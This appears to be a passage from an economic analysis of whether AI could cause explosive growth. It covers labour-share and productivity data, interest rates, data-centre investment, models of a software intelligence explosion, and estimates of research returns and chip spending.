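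Nordhaus's prediction is still correct for his own model, because he adjusts capital for quality, so a computer twice as good counts as two. Capital measured that way outgrows output in his simulation. The fall he found in the quality-adjusted American data therefore counts against his mechanism, but it provides little evidence about whether machines could drive growth in some other way.

The lab also leaves out the elasticity of substitution because it is hard to estimate promptly and consistently. It omits productivity gains missing from the official accounts because the lab does not yet have a regular source for them.

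### Interest rates as an early signal

Interest rates could rise before machines replace any workers, because savers want a higher return when they expect faster growth. The lab cites a 2025 paper by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that formalises this argument. Once automation was under way, a higher marginal product of capital would also raise rates.

Hanson's equation for savers, r = p + ag, can be used to estimate how much expected explosive growth would raise interest rates. His figures implied a return of 5 per cent at 2 per cent growth. If everyone were certain that growth would stay at 2 per cent for five years and then jump to 30 per cent, expected growth over the decade would average about 15 per cent, and the ten-year rate would rise to about 18 per cent. No country has real interest rates close to this, so investors are clearly not confident that such a jump is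 coming.

Savers could still think the jump possible. If they gave it a 10 per cent chance, the same preferences would raise the ten-year rate by only about three quarters of a percentage point. People value a safe payment most in the futures where they are poor, so the chance of enormous riches has little effect on its price. A rise of that size is hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Hanson's equation also fits past changes in returns badly, which is another reason not to infer probabilities from bond prices.

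The lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, a safe asset, and automation may affect safe and risky returns differently. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that automation raises the return on wealth because firms want more capital and savers supply more only at a higher price. In their basic model, families sometimes lose or spend their whole fortune, and the return is

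r = discount rate + d × a × capital's net share

where d is the yearly chance of losing the fortune and a is again the reluctance to let consumption rise steeply. If d is 4 per cent and a is 2, automation that raises capital's net share from 20 to 30 per cent of income raises the return by 0.8 points. In the standard model with a single representative household, d is zero and automation leaves the long-run return unchanged.

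When Moll and colleagues add safe bonds and risky capital to the model, automation widens the gap between their returns and may raise or lower the safe rate. They estimate that the return on American investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, while safe rates have fallen. This fits their theory, but the estimates do not separate the effect of automation from those of market power or changes in risk. They set the amount of automation in their simulations to match the fall in labour's share of income since 1980, so the simulations cannot test whether automation caused that fall.

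A low yield on safe bonds is therefore poor evidence that machines are not replacing workers, though it is better evidence about whether savers expect their incomes to rise rapidly.

### The newest official figures

Labour's share of output in the American non-farm business sector fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low came one quarter earlier, as the bureau reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

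Workers' share is lower when measured against gross domestic income, a wider measure that includes items such as the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits on this basis. 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

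The non-labour share of income in the non-farm business sector is now 47.3 per cent, which again includes pure profit and land rent. If this share keeps rising at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80 per cent in about 70 years, or around 2096. More than a decade of additional data has barely changed his projected date.

The productivity data are less dramatic. Output per hour in the same sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6 per cent, so a single revision changed the figure by more than half of a normal year's growth. The bureau's estimate of growth over the whole year changed less, from 2.1 per cent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 per cent.

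| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |

Growth has picked up since the weak years after 2007, but only to its long-run average. In manufacturing, where robots are most common, output per hour has risen by just 0.3 per cent a year since 2019. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the latest figures came out.

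### What data centres have added

Investment has changed much more than productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's forecasting model to estimate that the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small mainly because he assumes that three quarters of the spending goes on imports, which do not count as American output. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders spend more, brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. In *What If?*, a longer account of such simulations, Furman warns that this model tends to show small responses and may understate them.

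Furman's estimate measures the demand created by building data centres. It leaves out what the finished data centres produce, which is what matters for reinvestment. An imported chip also adds as much to America's capital as a domestic one. Furman sees signs of productivity gains from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the spending will average about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the American booms in canals, railways or electrification. In the Solow economy described earlier, extra investment on that scale would raise growth by about 0.4 percentage points at first, and the effect would then fade. The real effect could be smaller because chips go out of date quickly and other investment has shrunk. According to Furman, private investment excluding computers, communications equipment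 and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. The effect could be larger if the new capital replaces workers.

Van Nieuwerburgh also expects five large technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. That is more than the cash their operations generate, so they are reinvesting more than their whole return and borrowing or sharing ownership to cover the difference. One industry can expand its stock of chips quickly this way by drawing on everyone else's savings, but the world economy as a whole has no outside savers to draw on.

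### Which signs would come first

Interest rates and share prices should move first, since they depend on what investors expect. They are also most likely to give false alarms, because investors can be wrong. Investment in computers and power stations should come next, followed by a rising capital share in the industries that automate first. Total productivity and output should change last, because a fast-growing industry has to become large before it has much effect on the total. For example, an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy and grows by 50 per cent a year adds only 1 percentage point to total growth.

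When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its indicators in June, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators". The tracker nonetheless favours direct measures of economic impact over more speculative early ones, which makes it slower to detect a change but less likely to give a false signal.

Flat readings for output and productivity rule out an explosion already under way in the American economy as a whole. They do not rule out a small change in the trend, since Jones could not exclude a shift of well over one percentage point even with decades of data before and after it. They also do not show that an explosion is far away, as the example of the $2 million robot illustrated.

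How much warning the data would give depends on how quickly growth accelerates. If the growth rate started at 2.5 per cent a year and doubled every two years, it would reach 5 per cent after two years and pass 30 per cent after about seven. Official statistics would show the acceleration within a year or two. The network-adjusted shares could show it earlier, provided that the new machines came from industries statisticians already track.

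## Whether intelligence can be reinvested like capital

An acceleration that fast could begin inside the AI industry before it appeared in national accounts. Companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the systems that will replace them. If this work makes the next system better at the same work, machine intelligence earns something like a return, which its owners can reinvest. The strength of the comparison with capital depends on whether "more intelligence" means more computers or better software.

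| | Factory machine | Computer running AI | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Machines in use | Computing power | Work done per unit of computing power |
| Return | Output added, after wear | AI work added, after wear | Extra work from every computer that runs it |
| Reinvestment | Buying more machines | Buying more chips | Using AI work to find better methods |
| Wear | Parts wear out | Chips fail or become outdated | None, though better versions replace it |
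| Copying | Each copy costs about as much as the first | The same | Almost free, but each running copy needs a computer |

Computers are ordinary capital, while software is an idea. Suppose a laboratory's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers at once. To run 2,000, it can either double its computers or find a method that halves the computing power each researcher needs. The second set of computers costs as much as the first, but the method costs the same to discover whether the laboratory uses it on one computer or a million.

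Software also has diminishing returns, but for a different reason than machines do. An extra machine adds less when there is nobody to operate it, while further discoveries get harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. Finding the same method twice also adds nothing, whereas a second identical machine is still useful.

### When software progress sustains itself

Let S be the work that AI software does per unit of computing power, and R the research effort that goes into improving it. A common assumption, which Ord traces to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, is

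growth of S = c R^m S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent m measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If m is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and if m is 0.5, it gives 1.4 times. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth that a given effort achieves. (This m is unrelated to the sum of exponents in the discussion of the AK model, and R is not the return on capital, r.)

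While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by S. Substituting CS for R gives

growth of S = c C^m S^(m−b)

With computing power fixed, the growth rate rises if m is greater than b, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if m is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before. The table uses b = 1 and a first doubling time of one year.

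| m | Second doubling (years) | Tenth doubling (years) | All ten doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 20 |

Software becomes infinitely good after 7.7 years in the first row, while in the last row it keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. An m of 1.2 means doubling the effort more than doubles progress, which economists usually rule out for extra researchers because they get in one another's way. But the path depends only on the difference between m and b, so an m of 1 and a b of 0.8 would give the same doubling times.

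The ratio m/b is the research returns parameter, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It must exceed 1 for software progress to accelerate by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the ratio probably exceeds 1, because software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown.

S measures efficiency, so if S exploded, the amount of AI labour would too. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making each system more intelligent. He also warns that infinite efficiency would not guarantee ability at every task. AI has recently improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and unlimited computing power might not help much with the others.

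### Yudkowsky's case for reinvested intelligence

Tomasik asked why AI that improves AI should lead to runaway growth when the world economy, which also reinvests its own output, does not grow that way. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but have never been able to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better-designed minds. An AI could reinvest in all of these. The economy's growth record therefore comes from a feedback loop in which the inventors themselves stayed the same.

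He considers three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement gradually slows to a halt. In a "combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually and growth remains exponential, a view he attributes to Hanson. In an "explosion", which he expects, each improvement quickly makes a larger one possible.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle is human evolution. If better brains had become exponentially harder to produce, each step should have taken far longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so once a mutation made brains more efficient, a smaller brain could have done the same work with less energy. Brains instead grew to about four times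 the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better mental "software" had made additional "hardware" more worthwhile.

This is reasonable evidence against a fizzle but weak evidence for an explosion. Natural selection improved brains from outside, so it corresponds to research effort that does not grow with S. Yudkowsky thinks steady selection produced linear or slightly better than linear gains in intelligence. Linear gains from constant effort imply a b of 1. If m is also 1, growth is exponential, which is the combustion he wants to rule out. His case therefore depends on the gains having been better than linear, which we cannot establish from fossils. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time. If so, the same gains took more effort, and b was higher than the timing implies.

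Some of the human advantage may also be impossible to repeat. Once people could talk and write, knowledge accumulated across generations, which may explain most of the gap between people and chimpanzees. A species can cross the threshold to accumulating knowledge this way only once. Yudkowsky replies that we may have barely crossed it, since people cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another as AI systems could. That is possible, but it is a guess, and human evolution provides no evidence of how much direct copying would add.

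Computer chess provides more relevant evidence. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, so better methods more than made up for an 80 per cent cut in computing power. This shows that software can improve a great deal on fixed hardware, although people made the improvements and neither program could do research.

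### Thorstad's reply that research gets harder

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Replacing human researchers with AI would not replenish the easy discoveries, because the difficulty lies in the problem.

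These figures show that b is above zero, but AI progress would slow down only if b were greater than m, and the chip figures suggest the opposite. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the technology. If the chip designers had been programs whose numbers grew in line with the chips, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made much slower progress than they did.

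A rough calculation for farming gives a different answer. If yields rose by half over the 20 years and m is 1, the figures imply a b of about 1.6, so farming research could not have sustained itself even if better crops had somehow produced more researchers. The drug figures are harder to use because the number of approvals does not measure how much medicine improved. Research gets harder in all these fields, but at very different rates, so software needs its own estimate.

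Thorstad also uses the chip figures to correct Bostrom, who had assumed that computing power doubled on schedule with constant research effort. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, but the correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. The effort needed for one more doubling rose 18-fold, but a late doubling contains millions of times as many units as an early one, so the effort per unit fell steeply. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on another argument, that intelligence lags far behind computing power.

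He has better evidence for that. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

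An improvement can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. The loop depends on how much AI research a better system could do, which neither scale measures. Thorstad's evidence still matters, because m is low if large increases in computing power bring only small gains in useful research.

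His argument from bottlenecks is the hardest to answer. If nine tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. For AI research, the remaining tenth might be experiments that need a long run on a large number of chips. As thinking became faster, progress would increasingly depend on those experiments, and m would fall towards zero however well the software could think. In the equation, m and b are constants, but nobody has a good reason to expect that to hold over a millionfold improvement.

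Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge. He doubts that growth can be sustained over many orders of magnitude. His view is compatible with ten fast doublings followed by a slowdown, which would still increase the amount of AI labour about a thousandfold and be an enormous event.

### Several loops at once

AI work can be reinvested in more than software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many research sectors that use one another's discoveries. Automation sets off two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, better software helps design better chips, which run more software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing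 returns, even if no single loop is.

The technological loops can add up. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, the budget for chips is fixed, and chip research increases the computing power each dollar buys. Growth then accelerates if the research returns parameters for software and chips sum to more than 1. Software progress with a parameter of 0.8 would slow down by itself, but adding chip research at 0.3 brings the total to 1.1, and progress in both speeds up.

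The economic loop lowers the requirement much further. In the fully automated economy where land earned 5 per cent of income, total machine work would eventually grow 20 times as fast as software. If a constant share of that work goes into research, growth accelerates when 20m is greater than b, so a research returns parameter just above 0.05 would be enough. In general, the parameter has to exceed the share of income that goes to inputs, such as land, that nobody can accumulate.

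The effect of reinvesting intelligence depends partly on whether capital is reinvested too. With a fixed stock of computers, an m of 0.8 and a b of 1 give a slowdown. If people also reinvest output in computers, and computers do all the work, the same values give an explosion. But the explosion could be many decades away if machines are expensive relative to what they produce.

Davidson and colleagues get a much earlier date in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Such a small contribution from the rest of the economy can be enough to cross the threshold if the software loop is already close to it. That also makes the result fragile, since a slightly lower estimate of the returns to software research could put the total back below the threshold.

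They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. That condition is far from certain, given Jones and Tonetti's slow paths for the wider economy.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says more plainly that growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This requires increasing returns to everything people can accumulate, including technology, not just a profit on each investment.

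Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Their order makes sense, because chip production can grow by building more of the same factories, while research has to keep finding new ideas.

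### Researchers who repeat one another's work

If a laboratory doubles its AI researchers by copying them, the copies may all have the same idea. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that growth models don't fully account for this problem. They allow for some duplication, but they assume that enough researchers working at once could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell imagines a robot factory that tries to double its productivity in ten minutes by bringing in more engineers. No number of engineers would be enough, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next.

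Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at the same time. Better tools raise the limit. A good simulator, for example, would let the factory test many layouts at once. In the software equation, suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work together grows in proportion to S^q. If q is 1 or more, the limit never matters in the long run. If q is less than 1, growth accelerates only if qm is greater than b. With m at 1.2 and b at 1, q has to be above about 0.83. Between that threshold and 1, the explosion still happens but more slowly. At the threshold, growth is exponential.

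Nobody has measured q. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation could bring a large one-time jump in the limit. But copies of a current model share blind spots. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving growing teams of AI agents a fixed problem and a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

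Yudkowsky, on the opposite side of the debate, reached a related conclusion. He expected an AI to gain more from running faster minds than from running more of them, because adding minds does not speed up steps that must be taken in sequence. He expected better-designed minds to bring the largest gains. If he is right, models that count only the number of AI researchers understate what reinvestment could achieve and overstate what copying alone could achieve.

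### How long each cycle takes

Every return is earned over some period, and Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show why the length of that period matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared late. If all of them had appeared at once, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

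An investment that earns 0.1 per cent an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the owner can reinvest the returns every hour, far outperforming one that multiplies money by 100 in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its own code and use existing computers rather than wait for new chip factories.

According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the software loop has the shortest delays of the three, where someone has to train a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest, where someone has to build a factory. Chip production is therefore both the slowest loop and the one most likely to sustain acceleration. Ord gives a wider range. Changing the program that directs an AI model's work can take seconds, improving how companies train models takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips could take decades.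 He doubts that the fastest loops would get far, since they change only a small part of the system.

His analysis, which Forethought published in August 2026, shows that a singularity depends more on shortening these delays than on increasing the gain from each cycle. Suppose a system of ability A adds A² to its ability in each cycle. Starting from 1, it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after five cycles. The growth rate rises without limit, but ability is finite after any number of cycles. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², which leaves out the delay, reaches infinity in the time of one cycle. Conversely, a system that adds only one unit per cycle reaches infinity in finite time if each cycle takes half as long as the one before.

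An m greater than b therefore implies acceleration, but it implies a singularity only if cycles can become arbitrarily short. In the earlier example with an m of 1.2, suppose that each cycle doubles software and that no cycle can take less than three months. The first ten doublings still take 5.8 years, but after that software doubles every three months. At 7.7 years, when the equation gives infinity, software is about 130,000 times as good as at the start, and it keeps improving 16-fold a year.

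Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would at first be exponential, at the speed of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, cycles would shorten and growth would accelerate. Once cycles couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the system approached some limit. That limit could come from the chips, the training data or the type of software, long before intelligence itself reached any maximum.

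During the accelerating phase, ability might grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If that pattern continued, ability after t months would follow e^(0.05t²), which outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the summary of an interview he gave in July, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

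### Which restraints on capital carry over

Scarce labour has been the main restraint on capital so far, but it need not restrain intelligence. If an AI can do all the work of a researcher, labour is no longer scarce in software research once there are computers to run copies of the AI. This holds only if the AI does all the work. Suppose AI and human work combine in research as capital and labour do in the Solow model, with exponents of 0.8 for AI and 0.2 for people. If the number of people is fixed, R grows in proportion to S^0.8, so an m of 1.2 is effectively 0.96. With b at 1, progress then slows down even though AI does most of the work.

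Spending by owners is also a weaker restraint, because they can profit from a better algorithm without using it up. The nearest equivalent to consumption is running AI for customers instead of for research. If a laboratory that had used all its computing power for research switched half of it to customers, the first doubling in the m = 1.2 example would take 2.3 years instead of one, and the time until the equation gives infinity would increase from 7.7 years to about 18. The delay is substantial, but m is still greater than b, so owners could stop the acceleration only by repeatedly cutting the research share as software improved. Spending matters more for the loops that need new chips and factories, since chips and factories compete with everything else people want to buy.

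Fixed inputs limit the reinvestment of intelligence as they do that of capital. Better software can get more work out of a chip, but adding chips takes factories and electricity. For explosive growth with computing power fixed, the research returns parameter for software has to exceed 1. If people can accumulate computers and every other input except land, the parameter only has to exceed land's share of income, which is small. Estimates of software progress are therefore of little use for predicting growth unless we know which other inputs can grow along with software.

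Complementarity matters here too, and it can undo the more favourable of these two conditions. The figure of 0.05 holds only while land's share of income stays at 5 per cent. If land or another fixed input is a gross complement to machines, its share rises towards 1 as machines accumulate, and the required parameter rises with it. Experiments could limit research in the same way, since a million AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

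## What AI progress shows so far about reinvestment

AI is improving so quickly that a loop of this kind may already be running. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. On mostly software tasks, this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Reinvested AI work could produce this trend, but so could investors paying for more chips and researchers every year.

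### Two laboratories with the same trend

We cannot tell from the trend alone whether progress comes from outside investment or from AI improving itself. For example, if m and b both equal 1 in the software equation, the growth rate of S is cR/S, where S is the efficiency of software and R is research effort. In a funded laboratory, people do all the research, and investors double the staff and computers every year. In a self-improving laboratory, the staff and computers stay fixed, but AI does all the research, so R rises in proportion to S. If software efficiency doubles in the first year in both laboratories, then efficiency and research effort double every year after that in both, and their records are identical.

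Suppose outside funding stops growing. The self-improving laboratory is unaffected, but effort in the funded one stays level while improvements keep getting harder, so its next three doublings take 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years.

An accelerating trend would not distinguish the two cases either. If investors began to triple the funded laboratory's resources each year, its software would eventually triple each year too. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what went into the research and who did it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish the share of AI research that AI performs and how they divide their computing power.

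### More chips and better chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, after the success of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Total capacity, which counts all the chips sold so far, grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers. Capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold. It grew faster largely because newer chips run agents better than one would expect from their raw speed. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

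Computing capacity can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if chip sales keep rising. If sales stayed at their latest level, capacity would grow by 92 per cent in the first year, 48 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third, even if no chips failed.

Most of the growth in computing seems to come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip provided 2.3 times as much computing per dollar in late 2025 as its H100, which went on sale about three years earlier. That is an improvement of about a third each year, so spending would have had to grow about 1.9-fold a year to account for the rest of the 2.5-fold annual growth. This split is rough because Google's and Amazon's own chips cost those companies much less per unit of computing, and the mix of chips changes.

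The same comparison shows how fast chips lose value. If a new chip does 2.3 times as much per dollar, the old one is worth at most 43 per cent of its original price to a buyer who can get either. That is a loss of about a quarter of its value each year, compared with 5 per cent for capital in the Solow economy. The owner of an H100 that cost $25,000 therefore has to earn about $6,000 from it above running costs in the first year to break even. The loss may be smaller while chips are scarce. Epoch AI thinks demand may soon exceed the capacity to serve it, which would raise the price of using the best models and help keep old chips in use.

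Obsolescence hardly slows the growth of total capacity now, because new chips provide far more capacity than old ones. In Epoch AI's older data on Nvidia, a generation of chips typically made up less than half of total capacity about four years after its launch.

Money cannot buy unlimited chips at short notice. Li and Bye (2026) report in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production. They still estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

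### Who pays for the chips

AI companies reinvest their returns when they use revenue from sales to buy more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth of the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and threefold at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. If revenue keeps growing faster than spending, it will cover a growing share of that spending. For example, if revenue covers a quarter of a company's spending, then grows eightfold in a year while spending grows fourfold, it will cover half of spending at the end of that year.

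But much of the money still comes from outside. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, reports that the company's share prospectus lists $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments, more than six years of spending at that rate. Anthropic then sold shares worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press (November 2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That money came from other people's savings and would pay for about two years of computing at that rate.

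The large cloud companies that build most of the data centres also need outside money, as Van Nieuwerburgh's projection implied. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined investment would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers* (Linford, 2026) reports that Amazon invested more than $77 billion in its latest quarter, over twice its cash flow. Nvidia has discussed guaranteeing a customer's loans. Much of the cash these companies generate comes from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, so it is not a return on AI.

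An AI company's computing power can also grow faster than the total supply of chips if the company takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so their shares can keep rising for a while. If a company's computing power grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, a company with a tenth of the total would have all of it in about five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, just as a family's fortune can't outgrow the economy forever.

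### How fast efficiency improves

Better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) combined scores from many tests into one scale of ability, then compared models with similar scores but different amounts of training. It estimated that a model needs about a sixth as much computing power to train as an equally able one did a year earlier.

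An estimate based on prices is lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what customers pay for a fixed level of performance and, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, finds that efficiency improves about threefold a year. This is the efficiency of running models rather than training them, so the two estimates need not match.

The leading companies have better data than outsiders. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of this number have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computing power used to train recent models, they will underestimate how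 much of the progress came from better algorithms.

Efficient methods may themselves depend on outside money, which would make them less helpful to the software loop. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. Some methods also work well only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that work equally well at any size explained less than a hundredfold of it. Most of the gain the paper could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with scale, so buying more chips makes the same software look more efficient.

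### Estimates of the research returns parameter

The research returns parameter is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software progress can accelerate by itself only if this parameter exceeds 1. Efficiency that grows sixfold in a year doubles about 2.6 times, and efficiency that grows threefold doubles about 1.6 times. Combining these two rates with the growth of computing spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, a crude measure of research input, gives four estimates of the parameter.

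| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research input grows 3-fold | Research input grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The results fall on both sides of the threshold, and they depend as much on the choice of input as on the choice of efficiency estimate. Spending on computing includes the cost of serving customers. Counting researchers instead would give a much higher parameter, because staff numbers have grown more slowly, but it would attribute to the researchers all the progress that their extra chips made possible.

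Published estimates have the same problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well recorded. For image recognition, Forethought cites an estimate of about 1.4 based on Epoch AI's data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a middle value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4, at which progress would fade quickly, to 3.6, at which it would explode.

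More data of the same kind would not narrow this range much. Research input and efficiency have both grown fairly steadily, so the data include few changes in effort that could show how progress responds. The estimates also come from a period when people did most of the research, and the parameter could fall as the easier improvements run out.

### Can research effort replace computing power?

If AI supplies unlimited researchers but the number of chips stays fixed, progress depends on how easily research effort can substitute for computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used more of it per researcher,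 and they inferred the elasticity from the size of that increase.

The first model treats all computing power alike and estimates an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of 2.58, which means that one can easily replace the other. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI models, so it uses the cost of a large experiment as the relevant price. Its estimate is −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

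If experiments account for half of research costs, the formula for weak links implies that unlimited researchers would not speed up research at all when the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is zero. They would double its pace at an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it 16-fold at 0.8. At 1 or above, the gain would have no limit. Whitfill and Wu had only four companies to study and had to estimate some of their spending and pay. Better financial data alone would not resolve the disagreement, because it is also unknown whether small experiments can replace large ones.

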